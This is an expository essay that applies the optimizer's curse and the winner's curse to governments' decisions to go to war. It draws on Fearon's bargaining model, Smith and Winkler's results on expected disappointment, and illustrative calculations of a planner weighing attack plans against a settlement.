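# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse as sources of optimism about fighting

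## Deciding to fight on uncertain estimates

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than its estimate. It arises even when the analysis is honest and errs upwards no more often than downwards. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the estimate for the top option is usually at least somewhat too high. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions. When several bidders each guess what an oil field is worth, the one who guesses highest gets the field and has probably guessed too high. The name "optimizer's curse" seems to come from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler, in *The optimizer's curse* (2006).

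Going to war is a choice among options with uncertain payoffs, so the optimizer's curse ought to apply to it, and governments do seem to expect too much of war. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who found at least some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments whose analysts gave them gloomy estimates mostly stayed at peace and so are missing from the record. The wars that did happen would show too much optimism even if governments on the whole judged their chances without bias.

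### Three plans and a settlement

Suppose a government disputes a territory with its neighbour, and the whole territory's value is set at 1. A planner can accept a peaceful settlement that leaves her side half the territory, worth 0.5, or choose one of three plans of attack. Her staff has scored each plan with a combat model.

Such scores contain a good deal of judgement, even though they look exact. In the model of *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022), the commander of the "blue side" rates a strategy on how his strength at the end of the battle compares with the enemy's and with a minimum he has set, and on the fresh forces he has left. A formula adds these up using weights fixed beforehand, and the choice of strategy depends strongly on the weights.

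An option's value estimate is the number an analysis gives it before anyone chooses. The option's true value is the average payoff it would bring if the government could try it many times. The error is the estimate minus the true value. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero over many repetitions, but it can still be badly wrong in any one case.

Now suppose all three attacks have a true value of 0.4, which is worse than the settlement, so a planner who knew the truth would settle. She has only the estimates, which follow a bell curve centred on 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two in three fall within 0.15 of the true value. If the staff had drawn up a single plan, its estimate would exceed the settlement's 0.5 about one time in four, and she would attack by mistake. With three plans whose errors are independent, at least one looks better than the settlement 58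 per cent of the time. The estimates for each plan are no more optimistic on average than before, but three plans give more chances for a large upward error.

When someone selects the option with the highest estimate, the average gap between that estimate and the option's true value is the expected disappointment. The planner's three attack plans are each worth 0.4, but the highest of her three estimates averages about 0.53, so her expected disappointment is about 0.13. The average gap is larger still in the cases where she actually attacks. The arithmetic follows an example of Smith and Winkler's that the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces. In that example, three options are all truly worth zero, the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, and the expected disappointment is 0.85.

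The disappointment shrinks when one option is much better than the rest. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart. So the curse is strongest among plans of about equal merit. It hardly matters which of these plans the planner picks, but the decision to fight at all matters a great deal, and she makes it by comparing the inflated estimate with the settlement.

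### War as a costly gamble

The value of 0.4 comes from a simple model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which treats war as a costly lottery. A side that fights wins the whole prize, worth 1, with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and bears a cost c either way. Its expected payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c, or p − c. A plan with a 60 per cent chance of victory and a cost of 0.2 is therefore worth 0.4. The cost is measured relative to the value of the prize, so a state with little to gain from winning has a large c even if the fighting would do it little damage.

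Call the two sides A and B, and their costs of war cA and cB. If A wins with probability p, A's payoff from war is p − cA and B's is 1 − p − cB. Suppose a settlement gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, that is, if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any share between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

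Fearon gives the example of two players dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off. In his lecture notes on the same model, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that the two sides' war payoffs add up to less than the total value in dispute, so at most one side can do better by fighting than by keeping the present border. If analysts in both capitals conclude that an attack beats the status quo, at least one team has made a mistake.

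The result assumes that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, that governments are not risk-seeking, and that they can divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks that indivisible prizes are rarer than they seem, because governments can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

Inflated estimates can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. If A overrates its payoff from war by eA and B by eB, the smallest shares they will accept add up to 1 − (cA + cB) + (eA + eB). No division satisfies both once their combined overestimate, eA + eB, exceeds the combined cost of war, cA + cB. This situation is called mutual optimism. In the $100 dispute, if each player is sure of winning, each demands at least $80.

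Selection alone could lead to war, but when war is expensive the estimates must be very noisy. Suppose each player picks the best-looking of three equally good plans. The bargaining range is $40 wide, so each side's estimate must be about $20 too high to eliminate it. For estimates to be that inflated on average, the errors need a standard deviation of roughly $24. If the players know the costs, they must routinely misjudge the chance of victory by 24 percentage points. If war cost each of them only $5, a standard deviation of $6 would be enough. Selection by itself explains wars that are cheap, or look cheap beforehand, better than ruinous ones.

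Optimism is not necessary for war, either. Fearon shows that A can agree with B about who would win and still demand too much, because A does not know how much B minds the losses from fighting. Governments may also fail to settle because one of them cannot trust the other to keep the deal.

### Where the optimism comes from

Fearon lists reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win. Emotional commitments may colour leaders' military judgement, analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and each side may know things that the other does not. Disagreement alone is not optimism, because analysts confused by complexity should underrate their own side as often as they overrate it. But when a planner acts on the most favourable of several such estimates, random errors produce false optimism, and the planner will on average overestimate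 how well fighting will turn out.

Trained people make this mistake even outside war. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making that *Management Science* had published over the past decade. All but two used a model estimated from data to work out what a chosen policy would achieve, a method that overstates the benefit. (They call this effect the winner's curse; Smith and Winkler call it the optimizer's curse.) They found that the method can produce large, spurious gains even when all the usual justifications for it hold. If peer-reviewed researchers overlook the problem, a general staff in a crisis may well do so too.

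Psychological bias is different because its errors lean one way before anyone chooses. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), he likens the pattern to what he has found among students and financial professionals. Overconfidence here means being surer than one's record warrants, so a person can be too sure of defeat as well as of victory.

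Friedman also found that the officials tended to judge false statements true, which he showed by reversing the wording of questions. This seems to imply that officials may overrate an attack's chances when asked whether it will succeed and underrate them when asked whether it will fail. The person who writes the question would then have a lot of influence over the estimate.

Some biases can favour war without inflating estimates of success. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon's argument about aversion to certain losses. Most people who must choose between losing $890 for sure and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, though its average loss is $900. A government that sees a settlement as a certain loss might fight for the same reason, even if it judges its chances accurately. Johnson and Tierney argue in *The Rubicon Theory of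 War* that people's susceptibility to bias shifts once they have made a decision. Their article for the Belfer Center describes confidence in victory rising as war approached, in cases from 1914 to Iraq in 2003. An overestimate of this kind adds to any that selection has already produced.

Experience may not remove such biases. Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) presents evolutionary models in which overconfident strategies are the only equilibrium when the prize is large enough relative to the losses from competing for it.

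Private information can make both sides optimistic about a war even when neither is biased. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimated probabilities of winning added up to well over 1. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew far more than Russia did about how good the untested Japanese army was.

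Slantchev calculates how far apart beliefs must be for this to cause a war. Suppose A is either strong, winning with probability pH, or weak, winning with probability pL, and let qA and qB be the probabilities that A and B assign to A being strong. No settlement satisfies both when (qA − qB) × (pH − pL) is greater than cA + cB, the sum of their costs of fighting. If pH is 0.8, pL is 0.4 and each side's cost is 0.1, qA must exceed qB by more than 0.5.

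Two rational governments could in principle pool what they know and agree on an estimate, but a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may lose its advantage by revealing it. Slantchev's example is China, which secretly moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950. Revealing them might have kept the Americans south of the 38th parallel, or it might have led the Americans to bomb them. Even without disclosure, a government can learn something from its rival's willingness to fight, and if it ignores this, it suffers a version of the winner's curse.

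The errors have different causes, so they need different remedies. To correct for selection, a planner can have a new team, which has not seen the first scores, estimate the winning plan afresh. Or she can use shrinkage, which moves every estimate towards the usual result for plans of that kind and moves the noisy ones further. A new team will not correct a bias it shares with the first. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* gives Imperial Germany before 1914 as a case in which optimism and appeals to history, influenced by the victory of 1870, skewed military planning. A bias like that affects every plan, so comparing or averaging the plans does not remove it. Training looks more promising there. Friedman showed officials data on patterns of overconfidence, and two minutes of this training substantially improved their judgements, although these were survey answers and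 not war plans. None of these remedies will reveal a hidden army, which takes spies or a signal that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. The wrong remedy can also do harm, since analysts who learn to lower estimates that were already unbiased will become too pessimistic.

### Fighting, or whatever is noisy and numerous

Selection can bias a planner towards settling as well as towards fighting. In the reverse of the earlier case, the planner has one plan of attack that she knows is worth 0.5 and three draft settlements, each truly worth 0.4. If her diplomats score the settlements with the same scatter as before, she settles by mistake 58 per cent of the time.

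When a leader compares one plan of attack with one settlement, how often she chooses each does not depend on which estimate is noisy. If the attack is worth 0.4 and the settlement 0.5, she attacks wrongly one time in four whether the uncertainty is in her estimate of the attack or of the settlement. Which estimate is noisy affects only which option tends to turn out worse than she expected when she picks it. With several options, it also affects her choice, because the option whose estimates vary most produces the most extreme ones.

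There are reasons to think that the value of an attack is often harder to estimate than that of other options, and that governments often have more attacks to choose from. A government knows roughly what the status quo is worth because it lives under it, while the payoff of an attack may depend on a weapon that nobody has used in battle. Slantchev says untested technology can make war more likely by widening the gap between the outcomes the two sides expect. General staffs also routinely draw up plans of attack. But diplomats can draft any number of divisions of a territory, and the worth of a treaty depends on whether the rival will keep it, which may be as hard to estimate as the outcome of a battle. Choosing the best-looking option tends to favour whichever kind is hardest to estimate or most numerous, so whether it favours fighting depends partly on how governments plan.

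## Mathematical results: why the best-looking option disappoints

If every option's estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is worth no more than that estimate on average, and in nearly all cases its average worth is lower. This theorem, which underlies the optimizer's curse, holds for any number of options and any amount of noise, and the errors need not follow a bell curve. The size of the shortfall depends on the number of options, the noise, the shape of the error distribution, and how correlated the errors are.

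Others had noticed the effect before it had a name. K. C. Brown pointed out in a 1974 note on capital investment that the estimates for projects a company adopts will seem over-optimistic, because the company drops the projects with low estimates. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision maker gets and what they expected from the analysis. *The optimizer's curse* credits both papers.

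### The proof

Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best option. They may be the same, but the decision maker cannot tell. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the pick has the highest estimate of all.
2. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because it is unbiased.
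3. So the pick's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best true value.
4. The pick's true value cannot exceed the best true value. So the pick's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the pick's own true value.

Step 2 does not apply to the pick, even though each option's estimate is unbiased. The true values alone determine which option is best, but the errors help determine which one is picked. Any one option's errors average zero over many repetitions, but its error tends to be high in the repetitions in which it is picked.

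The shortfall is zero if the decision maker is certain to pick the best option. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that the shortfall is positive whenever there is some chance of picking a worse one. With bell-curve errors there is always some chance of this, however small.

The proof also shows that disappointment has two parts. The first is the gap between the pick's estimate and the best true value, which steps 1 to 3 show is positive or zero on average. The second is the loss from choosing wrongly, which is the gap between the best true value and the pick's true value. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the first part the global winner's curse and the second part regret. Their averages over many repetitions add up to the expected disappointment.

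### The number of options

In Smith and Winkler's example of three options worth zero, the errors are independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has an even chance of falling below zero, so all three fall below it only one time in eight. The other seven times, the highest estimate is positive, so the decision maker expects a gain from an option worth nothing.

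The highest of the three estimates is below any number v only if all three are, so the chance of this is the cube of the chance that a single estimate is below v. This gives the distribution of the highest estimate, and its average is the expected disappointment of 0.85. If the errors have a standard deviation of s instead of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 × s. Adding the same amount to every true value doesn't change it.

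With K options, the cube becomes a Kth power. Let e(K) be the average of the highest of K independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When K options are equally good, the expected disappointment is e(K) × s. Smith and Winkler's figures for e(K) are 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

For 100 options, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest draws. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, and e(100) is about 2.51. Chen and Tyler (1999) give an easily computed approximation for any K, in which e(K) is close to the point on the bell curve below which a fraction 0.5264^(1/K) of draws fall. For 30 options, it gives 2.03, compared with the exact value of 2.04.

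The curse grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Going from one option to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations of disappointment, and going from ten to 100 adds less than one more. Doubling the disappointment of ten options would take roughly 600. A planner who compares a handful of options already faces much of the problem.

Ordinary bias adds to the disappointment caused by selection. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö consider four equally good options whose estimates are too high by 0.5 on average, again with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 1.53, of which 0.5 comes from bias and 1.03 from selection. With ten options, it rises to 2.04. Even if an organisation trained its analysts out of their optimism, the expected disappointment would still be 1.54, about three quarters of the total.

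All these numbers assume that errors follow a bell curve, and other kinds of error can inflate the highest estimate much more. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) derives an upper limit for a decision maker who knows the value of the best option exactly and has independent, unbiased estimates of m others. If the errors in those estimates all have a standard deviation of s, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by at most s × m/√(2(m + 1)) on average. With three uncertain options the limit is 1.06 × s, not much above the 0.89 × s that a bell curve produces when all the options are equally good. With 100 uncertain options the limit is 7.0 × s, compared with about 2.5 × s for a bell curve.

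Errors need not be very strange to come near that limit. Suppose an analysis is nearly always slightly too pessimistic, but one time in eighty it misses something crucial and its estimate is almost nine standard deviations too high, so that its errors average zero. With 100 equally good options, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one estimate contains such an error, in which case the decision maker will choose an option with such an error. The expected disappointment is about 6.3 standard deviations. If analyses of war are fairly accurate on most plans but wildly optimistic on a few, the bell-curve figures understate the expected disappointment, which also grows much faster with the number of plans considered than e(K) suggests.

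The curse can also arise within a single plan that leaves some choices for later. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses this in a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*. He and two co-authors had published on the curse in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. In their problem, a decision maker does not know which of several situations will arise, and in each she will have to choose between two options using estimates. To value the whole plan, she takes the higher estimate in every situation and averages over the situations. Averaging over many situations normally cancels random errors, but it does not cancel this inflation, because every number she averages is the higher of two estimates and so is too high on average. If the two options are equally good in every situation, the plan looks better than it is by 0.56 × s, no matter how many situations there are.

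### How much the options differ

To measure how the curse weakens when the options differ, Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. The table in their 2006 paper had wrong figures for the expected disappointment. At Δ = 1, for example, it printed 0.22 instead of 0.54. Tim Nieman, a consultant, noticed the problem, and Smith and Winkler traced it to a mistake in their simulation. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

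The original simulation seems to have measured only the first part of disappointment, which is how far the highest estimate is above the best true value. At Δ = 1 this averages about 0.22, matching the printed figure. The missing 0.32 is the average loss from sometimes picking a worse option. At Δ = 2 the first part is 0.05, which also matches the printed figure, but the correct disappointment is 0.21.

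The corrected table shows that disappointment falls more slowly as the options move further apart. In the printed table, a separation of 0.4 reduced disappointment from 0.85 to 0.51. In the corrected table it is still 0.78 at that separation, and it only falls to about 0.2 when the options are two standard deviations apart. At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time but should still expect to be disappointed by more than half a standard deviation. Usually picking the best option gives little protection, because even that option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

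*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a more general result for scores that add up over many observations. Differences in the options' true values can only reduce the selection bias, and the bias per observation goes to zero as observations accumulate.

In practice nobody knows how far apart the true values are, but a planner may know how much options of a given kind usually vary. Suppose the true values of K options are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t (the true spread), and the errors are independent with standard deviation s (the error spread). We can then calculate the expected disappointment in three steps.

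First, an estimate is a true value plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The highest of K estimates therefore averages m + e(K) × √(t² + s²).

Second, when an estimate is above m, error accounts on average for a fraction s²/(t² + s²) of the excess, according to the standard formula given by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö. If the true spread and the error spread are equal, that fraction is one half.

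Third, multiplying the average excess by that fraction gives the result:

expected disappointment = e(K) × s² / √(t² + s²)

When t is zero this reduces to e(K) × s, as before. The table gives the disappointment in units of s.

| Number of options | True values all equal | True spread equal to error spread | True spread three times error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
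| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

The formula implies that improving the estimates usually reduces disappointment more than cutting the number of options. With ten options and both spreads equal to 1, the disappointment is 1.09. Dropping half of the options reduces it to 0.82, while halving the error spread reduces it to 0.34. When the error spread s is small compared with the true spread, the disappointment is roughly proportional to s², so halving s cuts it by about three quarters.

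### Errors that the estimates share

The results so far assume independent errors, which is often unrealistic. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

An example with two equally good options shows the effect. Each looks either better or worse than it is by a fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75 per cent of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If both options always have the same error, they look too good half the time and too bad the other half, so the pick's estimate is right on average and the curse disappears.

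Between these extremes, suppose any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For bell-curve errors one can split each error into two independent parts, as *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) does for its variables. One part is the same for every option and has standard deviation √r × s. The other is the option's own and has standard deviation √(1 − r) × s. The shared part raises or lowers all the estimates equally, so it has no influence on which option wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts matter. For equally good options the expected disappointment is therefore

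√(1 − r) × e(K) × s

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the curse to 71 per cent of its size with independent errors, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it. When the true values vary, the earlier formula still works if (1 − r) × s² replaces s². Negative correlation makes the curse larger. For two equally good options, the disappointment is 0.56 × s with independent errors and 0.80 × s with errors that are exact opposites.

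A staff cannot fully protect itself from disappointment by basing all its plans on the same assumptions. A shared error drops out of the comparison only if it affects every option. If the decision maker knows the value of one option, such as keeping things as they are, a shared error makes all the others look better or worse than that one. Suppose ten plans have identical errors and are each exactly as good as a known alternative. The plans then behave like a single plan. Half the time they all look better than the alternative and the decision maker takes one, so the expected disappointment over all cases is 0.40 × s. That is much less than the 1.54 × s for independent errors, but the agreement among the ten plans may make her more confident than she should be.

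### When the best-looking option is still the right choice

Gelman stresses that the optimizer's curse inflates the naive estimate of what a choice will bring, but does not mean that the optimizer is making bad decisions.

In the simplest case, the options are of the same kind and the estimates are equally noisy. The best guess of each option's true value then comes from shrinking every estimate towards m by the same fraction. This lowers the high estimates but keeps them in the same order, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest best guess, and nobody with the same information could choose better. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that choosing by the raw estimates did best at limiting regret, even when other methods better predicted how the chosen option would turn out. Some of those methods set part of the data aside, which leaves less for finding the best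 option.

Looking at more options also helps, even though it increases the disappointment, because the pick's true value averages m + e(K) × t²/√(t² + s²), which rises with K. With both spreads equal to 1, the best-looking of ten options is worth on average 1.09 more than a typical one, while its estimate is on average 2.18 higher than a typical option's value. For the best-looking of 100, the figures are 1.77 and 3.55. In both cases, the true advantage averages about half the estimated one.

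This argument fails when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels add one roll of a twenty-sided die to the true number and subtract another. When the commenter generated these nine labels, five were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have received 45 coins instead of 50.

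Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give a more extreme example with twenty options. For ten of them, the true values have a spread of 4 and the estimation errors a spread of 1. For the other ten, the true values have a spread of 1 and the errors a spread of 10. By the formula above, the best-looking of the accurately estimated options is worth about 6 on average, and the best-looking of the noisy ones about 0.15, but the highest estimate belongs to a noisy option most of the time. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also biased the accurate estimates upwards by 2. Removing this bias lowered the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.40, because the bias had made the accurately estimated options more likely to be chosen.

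The argument also fails when the decision maker compares the pick with an alternative of known value, as a government may do when it weighs its best plan of attack against a settlement. Suppose she has ten uncertain options with a mean of 0 and both spreads equal to 1, and a known alternative worth exactly 1.5. On average, half of any apparent advantage is error, so she should take an uncertain option only if its estimate is above 3, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If she takes the estimates at face value, she gives up the known alternative whenever the highest estimate is above 1.5, which happens about 79 per cent of the time. The options she takes in those cases are worth about 1.2 on average, so although she chose correctly among the ten, she would usually have done better with the known alternative.

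## Models of one side choosing among plans of attack

A government that compares its best-looking plan of attack with a settlement will sometimes fight when it should have settled, even if it chose among the plans as well as anyone could. A model of one side's choice is enough to work out how often this happens. At first, the model can treat the enemy as one of the things that make a plan good or bad.

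### Overrating whatever one chooses

Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) gives a general economic model of this kind, though it is not about war. Each person chooses, from a finite number of actions, the one he thinks most likely to succeed. People start out with different beliefs about each action's chances and reason correctly from there. A person more often chooses an action whose chances he overestimates than one whose chances he underestimates, so he tends to be overoptimistic about his choice even if he was no more optimistic than anyone else about the actions as a whole.

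Suppose that every action in fact works half the time, and that a person's estimate of each action's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If he has two actions to choose from, he will on average give his pick a 67 per cent chance of success. The figure is 80 per cent with four actions and 90 per cent with nine. A second person whose estimates vary in the same way would on average give the first person's pick a 50 per cent chance.

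Smith and Winkler's decision maker has noisy estimates, and if someone explained the optimizer's curse to her, she would lower the highest one. Van den Steen's chooser is harder to correct because he thinks he is right and people who disagree with him are wrong, rather than seeing his beliefs as measurements with errors in them. Everyone in the model believes that his own choice is at least as good as anybody else's and that the others overrate theirs. Two general staffs could hold such views of each other for a long time, and explaining the curse to them might only make each more suspicious of the other's estimates.

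Van den Steen derives several other biases from the same mechanism. People blame outside factors when they fail and credit their own choice of action when they succeed. Too many expect to outperform others, and they think their estimates are more precise than they are. If generals behave like this, they learn little from defeat. A general who gave his plan an 80 per cent chance will tend to blame a loss on bad luck rather than on the plan, and he may trust his judgement just as much before the next war.

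The model works only if rational people with the same information can hold different beliefs. One could object to this assumption, but the objection seems weaker for war than for most subjects. Major wars are rare and differ a lot from one another, so two staffs have little shared evidence that would bring their beliefs closer.

### Twenty plans and a settlement

Suppose the same planner, who can still settle for 0.50, receives twenty plans of attack from her staff instead of three. The numbers here are illustrative. The plans' true payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In Fearon's terms, a typical plan has an even chance of winning the whole territory and a cost of fighting of 0.15. The staff's estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10.

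A planner who knew the true payoffs would nearly always settle, because there is only about a 3 per cent chance that any of the twenty plans is worth more than 0.50. But the highest of the twenty estimates averages about 0.56, while the plan it belongs to is worth about 0.39 on average. About 85 per cent of the time, at least one plan looks better than settling. With a single plan, the planner would have attacked 9 per cent of the time.

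The table shows how these chances change with the number of plans and the size of the errors.

| Number of plans | Chance that some plan is really better than settling | Chance that some plan looks better, error spread 0.05 | Chance that some plan looks better, error spread 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 38% |
| 10 | 1% | 16% | 61% |
| 20 | 3% | 29% | 85% |
| 40 | 5% | 50% | 98% |

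Improving the estimates again reduces mistaken attacks more than cutting the number of plans. With twenty plans and an error spread of 0.10, the chance of a mistaken attack is 85 per cent. Halving the number of plans would lower it to 61 per cent, and halving the error spread would lower it to 29 per cent.

When the planner does attack, her estimate averages 0.57 but the plan is worth only 0.39 on average, about 0.11 less than the settlement. Only about one in a hundred of these attacks is better than settling. She should not attack on any estimate. On average, four fifths of an estimate's excess over 0.35 is error, so a plan's expected payoff would exceed the settlement's 0.50 only if its estimate were above 1.10, and the whole territory is worth only 1.

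A planner with a single plan is about as overoptimistic when she attacks. Her estimate then averages 0.55, and the plan is again worth about 0.39. So having more plans makes mistaken attacks far more frequent but barely changes how optimistic each attacker is. A historian who studied only the wars would find about the same false optimism in both governments. To tell which one had searched through twenty plans, he would have to count the crises in which each government stayed at peace.

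This can also happen when the staff considers plans one at a time. Suppose a leader tells the staff to keep working until it has a plan that beats the settlement. Each new plan has a 9 per cent chance of seeming to do so, so the staff will need about eleven attempts on average. It can get the same result by revising a single plan until it scores high enough, provided that each revision changes the errors in its score as well as the plan.

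The leader may never learn that her staff compared several plans. If they brief her only on the highest-scoring one, she sees an estimate of 0.56 from analysts who have no record of exaggerating, and she might reasonably treat it as unbiased. To know how far to discount it, she would have to ask how many other plans the staff had scored, including the versions they threw away.

### Selection and other sources of optimism

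*The Rubicon Theory of War* starts from the paradox that fear and anxiety are widespread among states in peacetime, but overconfidence is common on the eve of war. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate could explain part of this without the shift in bias that Johnson and Tierney propose. In the example, the staff's average estimate for attacking is 0.35, well below the settlement, and only the top-ranked plan looks attractive. A government could therefore be wary of war in general but confident about a particular war.

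A historian with access to the archives could tell the two explanations apart, though both could be true of the same war. If selection is responsible, the high estimate comes before the decision and helps to cause it, and the estimates for the rejected plans are about right or slightly too low. If deciding itself changes leaders' minds, their confidence in the chosen plan should rise after the decision without any new information.

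Selection among plans of attack cannot explain all the optimism before wars. RSIS reports overconfidence among defenders as well as attackers, citing Britain, France and the Soviet Union's underestimation of Germany in the Second World War. A defender choosing a plan to hold its territory will tend to overrate that plan for the same reason an attacker does. But underestimating an enemy in general is a different mistake that would affect every plan.

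Friedman's survey, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives some idea of how large errors of judgement can be when nobody is choosing among plans. Its 1,894 officials judged how likely various statements were to be true, and only 58 per cent of the statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true. The officials did not choose which statements to judge, so selection of the best-looking option did not cause this gap. But random error may have caused part of it, since the statements someone rates at 90 per cent will include many he happened to overrate.

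An estimate can be unbiased and still fail Friedman's test. In the twenty-plan example, the errors in each plan's score average zero, but the plans that the staff scores at 0.50 are worth only 0.38 on average. If the staff passed the test, plans scored at 0.50 would be worth 0.50 on average. The scores would already be adjusted for noise, and the planner could use the highest one without lowering it. The model therefore assumes that staffs report raw scores, without this adjustment.

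Some analysts may be underconfident. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence office, which found that events the forecasters thought likely happened even more often than they said. For a staff like that, the best-looking plan could turn out better than its estimate. Friedman warns that intelligence analysts may not resemble national security officials in general, and it is uncertain how a general staff's scores compare with either group's.

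### When the neighbour can offer more

So far the settlement has been fixed at 0.50. If the neighbour can offer more, the planner's false optimism may win her territory instead of causing a war. Suppose the neighbour has not searched for plans of its own and expects about 0.35 from fighting, so it would give up as much as 0.65 to avoid war. The planner's highest estimate is above 0.65 only about 7 per cent of the time. In the other 93 per cent, there is a division that both sides prefer to war.

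In these cases she gains from her mistake. On average, she demands 0.56 to refrain from an attack worth 0.39. But the neighbour may suspect her of bluffing and refuse her demand, or its leaders may be unable to give up land and stay in power. The settlement then stays the same, and the chance of war rises back towards 85 per cent.

If the neighbour's staff also searches through twenty plans, each side's highest estimate averages 0.56. Together the two governments then expect about 1.12 from fighting over a territory worth 1, although a war can yield them only 0.70 after each side's cost of 0.15. Mutual optimism occurs more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent if each staff analyses only one plan.

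Each government will also be more disappointed than the one-sided model predicts. That model puts the true payoff of each side's chosen plan at 0.39, but those payoffs add up to 0.78, and the two sides have only 0.70 to share. A plan's payoff depends on the enemy's plan, and the staffs scored theirs against a typical one. If both sides choose plans that are somewhat better than typical, the advantages cancel out and each side gets about 0.35 on average. Each expected 0.56, so the disappointment is about 0.21 instead of 0.17.

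As in the $100 dispute, higher costs would make war by mistake much less likely. If each side's cost were 0.35 and everything else stayed the same, the two sides' highest estimates would add up to only about 0.72, and the governments would usually reach a settlement.

### Whether selection favours fighting

These results depend on the planner having twenty plans of attack whose worth she estimates with error and one settlement whose worth she knows exactly. If the settlement is worth 0.50 but her estimate of it is as noisy as her estimates of the plans, she attacks 69 per cent of the time instead of 85. If she has five draft settlements, each worth 0.50 and estimated with independent errors, she attacks only about 26 per cent of the time. The best-looking draft then has an average estimate of 0.62, so she usually chooses peace and expects too much from it.

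Five drafts were enough to outweigh twenty plans here because a typical draft was worth 0.15 more than a typical plan. Selection favours attacking only if the plans outnumber the drafts by enough, or their estimates are noisier by enough, to make up for attacks being worse on average.

A government's estimates are probably noisier for attacks than for settlements. A settlement that keeps most of the status quo is close to something the government already knows, while the enemy has reason to hide the forces that an attack would meet. Even a weak enemy can have reason to hide its forces, because an attacker who does not know about them may choose the wrong strategy.

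The enemy can also react. Suppose a plan's payoff averages 0.35 over three possible enemy responses, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. If the enemy finds the response that is worst for the attacker, the plan is worth about 0.31. A staff that scores its plans against an average response will therefore overrate every plan, and choosing the plan with the highest score adds to the error. A settlement needs the enemy's consent, so the enemy has less reason to spoil it at the start. It may still look for ways around the terms later, and a staff that ignores this will overrate settlements too.

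It is harder to say whether there are more possible attack plans or peace terms, since officers and diplomats can both vary their drafts almost without limit. The number of each that someone works out and scores seems to be what matters, and a government in a crisis may have many officers working on attacks and only a few diplomats working on terms. If so, the problem is how it has organised its staff, and it could assign more people to the peaceful options.

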